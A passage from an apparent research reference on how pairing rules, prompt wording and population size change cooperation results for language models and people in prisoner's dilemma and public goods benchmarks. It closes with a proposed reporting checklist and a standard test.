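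Agents can also have information about a partner they have never met. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, donors read about a recipient's recent behaviour before deciding how much to give. Such a donor may know more about a stranger than a SILICA agent knows about the early rounds with its only partner. In *SODE*'s group test, the same five agents meet again in every new set of matches, but they see only how often everyone cooperated or defected in earlier sets, so they cannot recognise a returning partner or retaliate for what it did before.

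#### What the prompt discloses

A prompt may not describe the actual pairing rule.

Vallinder and Hughes designed their pairings to eliminate direct reciprocity, but the system prompt they quote describes each agent only as "randomly paired with another individual" in every round. An agent could reasonably infer from this that it will meet the same individual again, and might therefore give more. The turnpike in Ghidoni and colleagues' experiment also ruled out repeat meetings, but the participants knew this.

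*SODE* has the opposite mismatch. In one condition, the prompt said that future opponents would see the agent's choice, although each trial was a single, self-contained round. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated 12 percentage points more often when told this than when told their choice was anonymous. Models trained mainly to follow instructions cooperated 4 points more often.

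Players can also have different information about the same game. Anwar and Georgalos told participants that there would be seven supergames but left the number out of GPT-5.2's prompt so that the model would treat each supergame as a separate encounter.

### A different pairing rule can reorder the models

Re-matching seems to affect some models' cooperation more than others', so benchmarks that match partners differently may rank the same models differently. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning fell from first place to last when co-players changed.

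The two families of models in *SODE* also swap ranks between tests. In 30-round games against scripts built to exploit them, instruction-tuned models were slow to retaliate, whereas reasoning models mostly ended up in mutual defection. By that test, the instruction-tuned models look more cooperative, perhaps too much so. But in single rounds with no information about the opponent's reputation, reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and instruction-tuned models 20%. The change in pairing could explain the reversal, but so could the changes in information and in the opponents' behaviour. The comparison covers only three reasoning models and two instruction-tuned ones.

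Huynh and colleagues show that population size can change which model does best. They measured what five models earned in groups of six, some made up of a single model and others mixed. They then calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more.

The best-performing model changed when the population reached seven or eight agents. Qwen3-235B did best in a population of six. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high.

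How models rank can depend on whom an agent compares itself with. All six members of a group face the same catastrophe, so the one who contributes least always does at least as well as the others, even if its low contribution causes the group to fail. Qwen3-235B tended to contribute least. In a larger population, agents also compare themselves with members of other groups, and groups of Gemini agents did well because they reliably met the target. When the risk was low, Qwen3-235B came out ahead in both populations.

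This result is calculated from measured payoffs, and it does not isolate the effect of pairing, because changing the population size also changes how quickly a strategy can spread. But a benchmark that ranks models by how well they would survive in a population has to choose a population size, and here that choice determines which model ranks first.

### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, a model plays copies of itself, which shows how a society would fare if everyone used the same model. In cross-play, it plays other models, scripts or people, which shows how it would fare in a particular mixed population.

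Three imaginary models illustrate the difference in ten-round games with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. One always cooperates, one plays tit-for-tat and one always defects. In cross-play, each model plays the other two once.

| | Cooperation, self-play | Cooperation, cross-play | Points per round, self-play | Points per round, cross-play | Win rate, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.50 | 25% |
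| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 55% | 3.00 | 1.95 | 25% |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 3.20 | 100% |

In self-play, the unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat player score the same, and the defector ranks last. The defector ranks first in cross-play, but that result depends on the pool. If two more tit-for-tat players join, tit-for-tat earns the most, at 2.48 points a round compared with 2.30 for the defector.

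Win rate is a poor measure of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma because a player who always defects can never finish behind. In their game collection, He and colleagues count the higher scorer in a two-player game as the winner and a tie as half a win. This scoring suits the bluffing games in the collection, but it rewards defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

Language models that cooperate reliably in self-play can fail when grouped with a different model. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the target was 120 units, which six players reach exactly if each contributes 2 units in each of ten rounds. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents did this and always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Qwen3-235B usually contributed until the last round and then gave nothing, which left the pool 2 units short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5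 agents did better after the same replacement because they contributed slightly more than needed.

Huynh and colleagues also tested whether models adapt to their partners by having them play with five scripted players at a time. In 186 of 1,000 such games, the models made the choices that would earn them the most. In all 186, this meant contributing the equal share that most of the models tended to contribute anyway. The models did not know that their partners were scripted, so some early contributions may have been sensible experiments, but two models kept contributing after they could no longer change the outcome.

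Cross-play results depend most on the opponents that appear most often. Payne and Alloui-Cros's main tournaments started with two copies each of ten scripts and two language models. Each language-model agent therefore played 20 of its 23 matches against scripts, two against the other model and only one against its own copy. Copies of higher-scoring players then replaced lower-scoring ones, so later scores came from a different mix of opponents.

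The Concordia contest tested agents in both "resident" and "visitor" scenarios. In resident scenarios, copies of the tested agent formed the majority and the organisers' own agents the minority. Visitor scenarios reversed this. An agent that enforces cooperation among its own copies might do well as a resident but struggle as a visitor, where it has to work out the other agents' conventions. Averaging scores across the two would hide that difference.

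### Human baselines from another protocol

Many benchmarks compare models with people, but people's cooperation rates also depend on how they are paired. For example, pairing affects the human range of 20% to 50%, which all twelve of SILICA's models fell outside.

SILICA attributes this range to *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-analysis of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, covering both one-shot and finitely repeated games. An earlier version (Mengel, 2015), based on 89 experiments, is more explicit about pairing and analyses fixed partners separately from random strangers and one-shot games. SILICA describes its range as the average cooperation rates across prisoner's dilemma studies, without limiting it to fixed partners. The range therefore very probably combines results from fixed partners and strangers, whereas SILICA's agents always play as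 fixed partners.

How much re-matching matters depends on the payoffs. In the 2015 version, Mengel found that partners cooperate more than strangers only if risk is high and temptation is low. Risk is the percentage a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and temptation is the percentage a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. With SILICA's payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 1, so the risk is 100%. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, so the temptation is 67%. The risk is clearly high, but it is less clear whether the temptation counts as low.

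The Brussels experiment had the same risk and a temptation of only 33%, and fixed partners there cooperated about twice as often as shuffled ones. Its results, and those of two other experiments on people, show that a single range does not work well for all pairing rules.

| Experiment with people | Pairing rule | Cooperation rate | Compared with 20–50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montero-Porras and colleagues | Fixed partners | 56.1% | Above |
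| Montero-Porras and colleagues | Random strangers | 28.5% | Within |
| Duffy and Ochs | Fixed partners | 54.9% | Above |
| Duffy and Ochs | Random strangers, mostly pools of 14 | 7.5% | Below |
| Ghidoni and colleagues | Random strangers, pools of 4 | 30% | Within |
| Ghidoni and colleagues | Random strangers, pools of 6 | 16% | Below |
| Ghidoni and colleagues | Turnpike | 18% | Below |

Five of these seven groups of people, including both groups with fixed partners, would fail SILICA's test for human-like cooperation. The experiments differ in payoffs and length as well as pairing, and any range of typical averages will leave out some groups. Still, falling outside that range is only weak evidence that a player does not behave like a person.

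Most of SILICA's models would probably still differ from humans even with a better baseline. Ten of them cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and the other two in 7% or fewer. Only the reasoning model R1-Distill comes near the roughly 55% cooperation rate of humans with fixed partners. It cooperated in 73% of rounds, with large differences between runs. Five models cooperated in essentially every round of every run. Some human pairs do that too, but in Brussels about as many pairs settled into mutual defection.

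A score within the range also doesn't show that a player is human-like. A simple learning program that repeats previously rewarded actions cooperated in 42% of rounds in SILICA's game.

SILICA's test of punishment in a public goods game may have a similar problem. Its human benchmark comes from Fehr and Gächter, who studied both partners and strangers, and SILICA's main text does not specify which it uses. But the direction of the result matters more here than the level. Punishment raised contributions in both human conditions and lowered them in four of the nine models that allow a comparison, so those four models differ from the human benchmark whichever condition SILICA used.

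### The case for keeping one protocol

A benchmark does not have to be comparable with every other benchmark, and its designers may have good reasons for keeping to one pairing rule. Zhu and colleagues, for example, wanted to know whether gossip could sustain cooperation, so they could not use fixed partners, who would have been able to reward each other directly.

The Concordia contest was designed to test whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. Its organisers kept the final scenarios secret and had every team use the same underlying model, Gemma 2, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. The same three agents ranked highest under four ranking methods, including the Elo system used in chess. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the final ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that those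 agents had adapted too closely to the practice material.

He and colleagues accept that a model's score depends on its opponents, so they balance the schedule. In two-player games, each of the ten models meets each of the others six times. This makes the comparison among those ten models fair, even though a different set of opponents might have produced different results.

Rankings like these are valid for the situation the benchmark represents. If someone is choosing an agent for a market full of strangers, a test with strangers is the right one, and an agent's results with fixed partners hardly matter. But the rankings can mislead people who assume the top model is the most cooperative in general, or who compare its score with one from another benchmark.

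Two benchmarks with the same pairing rule can still score the same behavior in opposite ways. In Zhu and colleagues' game without gossip, GPT-4o Mini donated in 36% of its decisions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never donated. Zhu and colleagues count this against GPT-4o Mini because their theory predicts that self-interested agents will refuse to donate. Vallinder and Hughes score a society by the resources it accumulates, which grow with every donation, so the same behavior would have raised the society's score.

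## How to report and standardise pairing rules

Economics journals already ask experimenters to share the instructions they gave participants. The American Economic Association's *Policy for Papers Conducting Experiments and Collecting Primary Data* calls for instructions clear enough for someone else to replicate the design. The journal Experimental Economics requires authors to submit the instructions with their manuscript, and the Economic Science Association (2022) also has authors deposit their software and raw data in a public repository.

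Instructions describe a pairing rule only in as much detail as participants needed. If participants are told that they will meet someone at random each round, the pool could be four people or 24. Readers can work out who met whom from the raw data only if the data identify every pair.

Human participants can usually believe their instructions, because *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that deceive participants. Researchers who test language models have no comparable rule, and some of their prompts describe the pairing incorrectly.

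*Reporting Guidelines for Experimental Research* (Gerber, Arceneaux and colleagues, 2014) gives political scientists a formal checklist of minimum standards for laboratory, field and survey experiments. JEPS, the journal that published it, makes authors answer every item, even if the answer is "not applicable". But Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that general standards cannot anticipate everything worth reporting in a particular study, and pairing matters mainly in games.

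### What the Cooperation Databank records

*The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) describes how trained coders entered 2,636 studies of human cooperation, published between 1958 and 2017, into a searchable database with 312 variables. The database records pairing only roughly, as "partner", "stranger" or "mixed". One record, for a prisoner's dilemma from 1997, gives the matching protocol as "Stranger" and the game as "One-shot". It has no field for the size of the pool or the probability of meeting the same partner again. The "Stranger" label would therefore cover people who played once, people who met repeatedly in groups of four, and people in a turnpike.

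Such a broad label predicts very little about cooperation. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* reports a meta-analysis of 2,340 cooperation rates from the Databank. Its coefficients imply that in paid games without sanctions, partners and strangers cooperate almost equally, differing by less than half a percentage point when cooperation is near 50%. With sanctions, they imply that partners cooperate five or six points more than strangers. The gap within the Brussels experiment was 28 points.

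The meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many other ways, so pairing could still have a large effect. Its "stranger" category also combines pools that behave differently, such as Ghidoni and colleagues' groups of four and six.

Balliet, Spadaro and colleagues reviewed the Databank's studies and found that early researchers mostly used partner matching, while later ones used partner and stranger matching about equally. An average human cooperation rate that relies on older studies is therefore weighted towards fixed partners.

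When second coders rechecked a sample of the articles, they disagreed too often with the first coders about the number of trials and about whether players learned after each round what others had done, so Spadaro and colleagues removed both variables. If trained coders cannot reliably extract these details, authors should state them in a fixed place.

### A platform with adjustable matching

Stanley and colleagues built repeat encounters into the Morality Game, an online platform that shows players how likely they are to face the same counterpart again. The researcher chooses a distribution of probabilities, and before each round the software draws a value from it for the players it has just matched. In larger groups, the software has to adjust the values, because if player 1 is certain to stay with player 2, and player 2 with player 3, then player 1 must also stay with player 3.

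This controls the chance of meeting in the next round, but not the chance of meeting at some point later in the game, which also depends on the number of players and rounds. A second mode keeps the probabilities constant throughout the experiment, but it works only for two-player games and cannot guarantee the probabilities if someone drops out. Dropout is a real risk online, partly because the platform ejects participants who are inactive for too long.

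The platform stores all of a study's settings in one file, and other researchers can copy them with a button. This makes its pairing rules much easier to reproduce than rules described in prose. Comparing its results with those of other experiments still requires care. If the researcher chooses a random ending, the continuation probability starts at 1 and later falls along an S-shaped curve, whereas most theory assumes a constant δ. The platform also defines "cooperation rate" as how far a choice falls short of the best joint payoff, so full cooperation scores 0.

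### Robustness audits

In 2026, researchers began calling for audits of language-model simulations, in which they would change details of a simulation and check whether its conclusions still hold. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a prompt's wording and layout affect cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of a prompt when two copies of the same model played each other.

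| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Layout of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 was prompted with a persona that was to be strategic and maximise its payoff. It cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as a plain paragraph and 23.0% when it was written as a descriptive bullet list. That difference is far larger than most effects of pairing.

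The effect of the format also depended on the opponent. The same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed scripts and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for the Claude and Gemini models, but smaller for DeepSeek's.

In *CoopEval*, the prompts for changing co-players arranged the history differently from the prompts for fixed ones. This difference probably explains only part of CoopEval's 36-point cooperation gap in the prisoner's dilemma, because layout changed cooperation by at most 14 points in Ye and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used different models and layouts, though.

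Ye and colleagues also provide TRAILS, a checklist of choices to audit. One entry covers the rules about who can interact with whom, which include pairing. They did not vary pairing in their prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players always stayed together.

Their scheme separates changes to the situation under study from changes to details of how the simulation was built. Pairing usually belongs to the situation, so if a result holds with fixed partners but not with strangers, the conclusion should be limited to fixed partners. But if a result disappears when a paragraph is reformatted as a bullet list, we may learn little from it about any social situation.

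### Counting independent groups

If the experimenter keeps redrawing pairs from the whole room, one person's choices can eventually influence everyone. A session with 24 people and ten rounds then produces 240 decisions but possibly only one independent observation. With fixed pairs, the same session provides up to 12 independent groups.

Fréchette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, distinguishes two reasons why people in the same session may behave alike. Static effects, such as the influence of a particular experimenter, stay the same throughout a session. Dynamic effects come from what happens during it. In one experiment that Fréchette describes, players chose numbers from 1 to 7, and their payoffs depended on their own choice and the group's median. The first-round median differed between sessions, but in all 12 sessions it remained the median in every later round.

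The design effect measures how much information this similarity costs:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of decisions in each cluster and ρ is the average correlation between two decisions in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative.

An example from Fréchette has two treatments, four sessions per treatment, 16 people per session and ten decisions per person, which gives 1,280 decisions in eight sessions of 160. If the correlation between decisions within a session (ρ) is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 159 × 0.05, or 8.95, and the decisions carry about as much information as 143 independent ones.

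The last column of the table shows how large the gap between the two treatments would typically have to be to be significant at the 5% level in a t-test on session averages, assuming cooperation is around 50%.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions | Gap needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,280 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 494 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 8.95 | 143 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 32.8 | 39 | 39 |
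| 1 | 160 | 8 | 87 |

Someone who treated all 1,280 decisions as independent would call a gap of 5.5 points significant. Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the gap needed. Fréchette calculates that using session averages can raise the required gap more than 15-fold, but that figure corresponds to the bottom row, where everyone in a session behaves identically.

#### Why smaller pools are not a free solution

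Splitting 24 people into six groups of four gives six observations instead of one, but it also raises the re-meeting probability from 0.04 to 0.33. The experimenter has therefore changed the pairing rule to improve the statistics. Ghidoni and colleagues' experiment shows this trade-off. It had 18 matching groups of four and 11 of six but only four turnpike sessions, even though the turnpike had more participants.

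Small groups can change behaviour even if players don't think about meeting again. Fréchette simulated players who choose option B only if they expect more than 60% of others to choose it, and who base that expectation on the partners they have met. About 40% choose B in the first round. By round 10, nobody does in a very large population, 2% do in pools of 16, and 17% do in groups of four. With only three possible partners, a few early choices of B can keep a whole group choosing it.

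Separate groups in one room, including fixed pairs, may still share static effects, such as the same experimenter. A turnpike design does not make people independent if they imitate what earlier partners did.

#### Sessions or individuals?

A common remedy is to cluster standard errors, which allows for decisions within a cluster to be related when calculating uncertainty. Fréchette considers clustering by session reasonable when the source of the similarity is unknown, but cautions that its reliability is uncertain with few sessions.

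Kim (2022) warns in *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level* that clustering by session can produce false positives. In an invented dataset, 24 participants behave very differently from one another, but sessions within each treatment have almost the same average. The difference between treatments has a t-statistic of 0.63, far from significant, when standard errors are clustered by participant, but 4.43 when they are clustered by session. Among 124 papers in *Experimental Economics* from 2010 to 2020 that mentioned clustered standard errors, Kim counted 40 that clustered by participant and 34 that clustered by session.

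Kim accepts session-level clustering if the design is meant to make players' choices strongly and positively related, but doubts that public goods games among strangers qualify. Someone who sees others contribute might give more or might free-ride. In Keser and van Winden's experiment, however, people mostly moved towards the others' average contribution. For social dilemmas, the matching group is therefore usually the right cluster. Researchers can easily calculate the result with clustering by person as well, and should be suspicious if clustering by group gives a smaller uncertainty.

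For language models, the natural unit is a complete run of a game. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition, but all the runs in a condition shared the same model and prompt, which act like a static session effect that more runs cannot average out. Another 30 runs with the plain paragraph would have made the estimate of GPT-5.2's 98.2% more precise, but would not have uncovered the 23.0%.

### A minimum report

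Ten items are enough to describe most pairing rules. The last column gives their values for Ye and colleagues' game between two copies of GPT-5.2.

| Item | What to state | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pool size | Players in each matching group, including any change through dropouts | 2 |
| Group size | Players in each game | 2 |
| Re-matching rate | Chance that a pair or group breaks up after a round | 0 |
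| Re-meeting probability | Chance of facing a given current partner in the next round, if there is one | 1 |
| Rounds and ending rule | Number of rounds or δ, and whether players know it | 10 rounds; main text does not say whether the models knew |
| Partner information | Which past moves a player sees, and for how many rounds | History as a table or narrative; main text does not give its length |
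| What players were told | The exact words about present and future partners | Not quoted in the main text |
| Opponent mix | People, scripts, copies or other models | A copy with the same persona format |
| Seeds | Random seeds for the pairings and the models | 30, matched across conditions |
| Independent groups | Number of groups or runs that cannot influence each other | 30 runs per condition |

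Even for a game with one fixed pair, the main text leaves three entries incomplete. Ye and colleagues sensibly put their full prompts in an appendix, but also putting the relevant sentence in a table would help a reader comparing ten benchmarks.

Readers can often calculate the re-meeting probability from the pool size and re-matching rate, but reporting all three lets them check the calculation and see which of the two similar terms is meant.

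The mix of opponents also matters for human baselines. In the meta-analysis of the Databank, 479 of the 2,340 cooperation rates came from studies in which people believed they were playing with real participants, but the experimenter determined the other side's moves. Those people were in a very different situation from a language model that plays copies of itself.

### A proposed standard test

The following test is this reference's own proposal. Players would face the same prisoner's dilemma under six conditions, which vary by whether they play with fixed partners, random strangers or perfect strangers, and by whether or not they can see their partner's record.

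Payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 with a continuation probability of 0.9 would be a good choice. Duffy and Ochs's experiment and CoopEval both used this game, apart from the scale of the payoffs, so results for people and language models already exist.

Each run would have 24 players, either in 12 fixed pairs or in one pool of strangers. Under perfect-stranger matching, players would run out of new partners after 23 rounds, and about 9% of supergames would last longer. If the players are language models, the researcher could draw the length of each supergame in advance and enlarge the pool in all six conditions when necessary. A laboratory experiment would probably have to announce a maximum length.

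The prompt would describe the real pairing rule in one sentence. The record would show the current partner's last three rounds, including the moves of the players they faced, and would look the same in every condition that includes it. Without the record, the prompt would contain no history. This would make each comparison fairly easy to interpret.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fixed partners and random strangers, no record | The effect of expecting to meet again |
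| Fixed partners and random strangers, record shown | The effect of keeping a partner when some history is visible either way |
| Random and perfect strangers, no record | The effect of a 1 in 23 chance of meeting again |
| Record and no record, fixed partners | The effect of seeing how the partner has treated you |
| Record and no record, perfect strangers | The effect of seeing how the partner treated others, and of having a record yourself |

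Current research on language models most clearly lacks the first comparison, because experiments that change the partner usually also change the history.

Removing all history has the drawback of ruling out contagion in the conditions without a record, because a model that cannot remember earlier defections cannot spread them from one partner to the next. People do remember, and an experimenter cannot make them forget what a fixed partner did, so a human version would have only five distinct conditions. Its results without a record would also not be directly comparable with the models'.

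Researchers should report the cooperation rate in every condition, for the first round and for all rounds, along with the differences between conditions and their uncertainty. A single average would hide the most important result, because a model that cooperates half the time with everyone would have the same average as one that always cooperates with fixed partners and never with random strangers.

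Plotting cooperation against the probability of re-meeting would show how quickly cooperation falls as that probability drops. The three pairing rules provide points at 1, 0.04 and 0, leaving a large gap between 0.04 and 1. Random stranger matching in groups of four would add a point at 0.33, close to where Ghidoni and colleagues found a possible threshold.

#### What it would cost

With 30 supergames per condition, 24 players and an average of ten rounds, the full test takes about 43,200 decisions per model. Fixed pairs do not influence each other, so 30 pairs could replace 30 full sets of 12 pairs, which would cut the total to about 30,000. It would be wise to spread the 30 supergames over three prompt formats. This adds no decisions and would show whether the effect of pairing holds under the kind of change that shifted GPT-5.2's result by 75 points.

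Human participants are much more expensive. With four sessions of 24 people per condition, the five-condition version needs 480 participants. Four sessions per condition is about the minimum, because a rank test comparing four sessions with four others cannot give a two-sided p-value below about 0.03. Without the record, the experiment needs 288 participants, somewhat more than the 218 in Ghidoni and colleagues' experiment.

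Small research groups could not run all these tests for every study, and they don't need to. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* answers the same objection by matching the amount of testing to the strength of the claim. An exploratory study needs less testing than one that explains why something happens, and a study meant to guide policy needs the most. The paper also suggests that researchers state which choices they did not test.

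A researcher who only wants to illustrate a possible behaviour could use one pairing rule and fill in the list above. A claim that a model treats strangers worse than regular partners would need at least the two conditions in the first comparison. Advice about deploying agents in a real market would need several models and prompt formats, and probably all six conditions.

#### Would a common standard narrow research?

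Stanley and colleagues deliberately limit their platform, the Morality Game, to fewer kinds of experiment so that each differs from the others along known dimensions. They contrast it with oTree, a programming tool that supports a much wider range of experiments because it does not standardise the interface, the procedure or the data. They think this freedom makes results hard to compare.

In research on pairing, for example, a standard limited to fixed partners and strangers would have excluded the network experiments in which players chose their own partners. Those experiments showed that frequent partner changes can raise cooperation. The Morality Game still supports less complex networks than Breadboard, a tool made for network experiments. Developers could also train their models on a public test, in which case good scores might be weak evidence of how the models would play other games.

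These objections apply much more to the test than to the list. Researchers can report the pool size, the ending rule and what players knew for almost any design. This includes designs with partner choice, where the re-matching rate would be a result instead of a setting. The test would do least harm as an addition to a study's own experiment. Researchers interested in gossip, for example, could keep their donor game and add the two perfect-strangers conditions, with and without a record, so that others could see how their models behave in a familiar setting. Changing the payoffs and wording from time to time would make it harder to train for the test.
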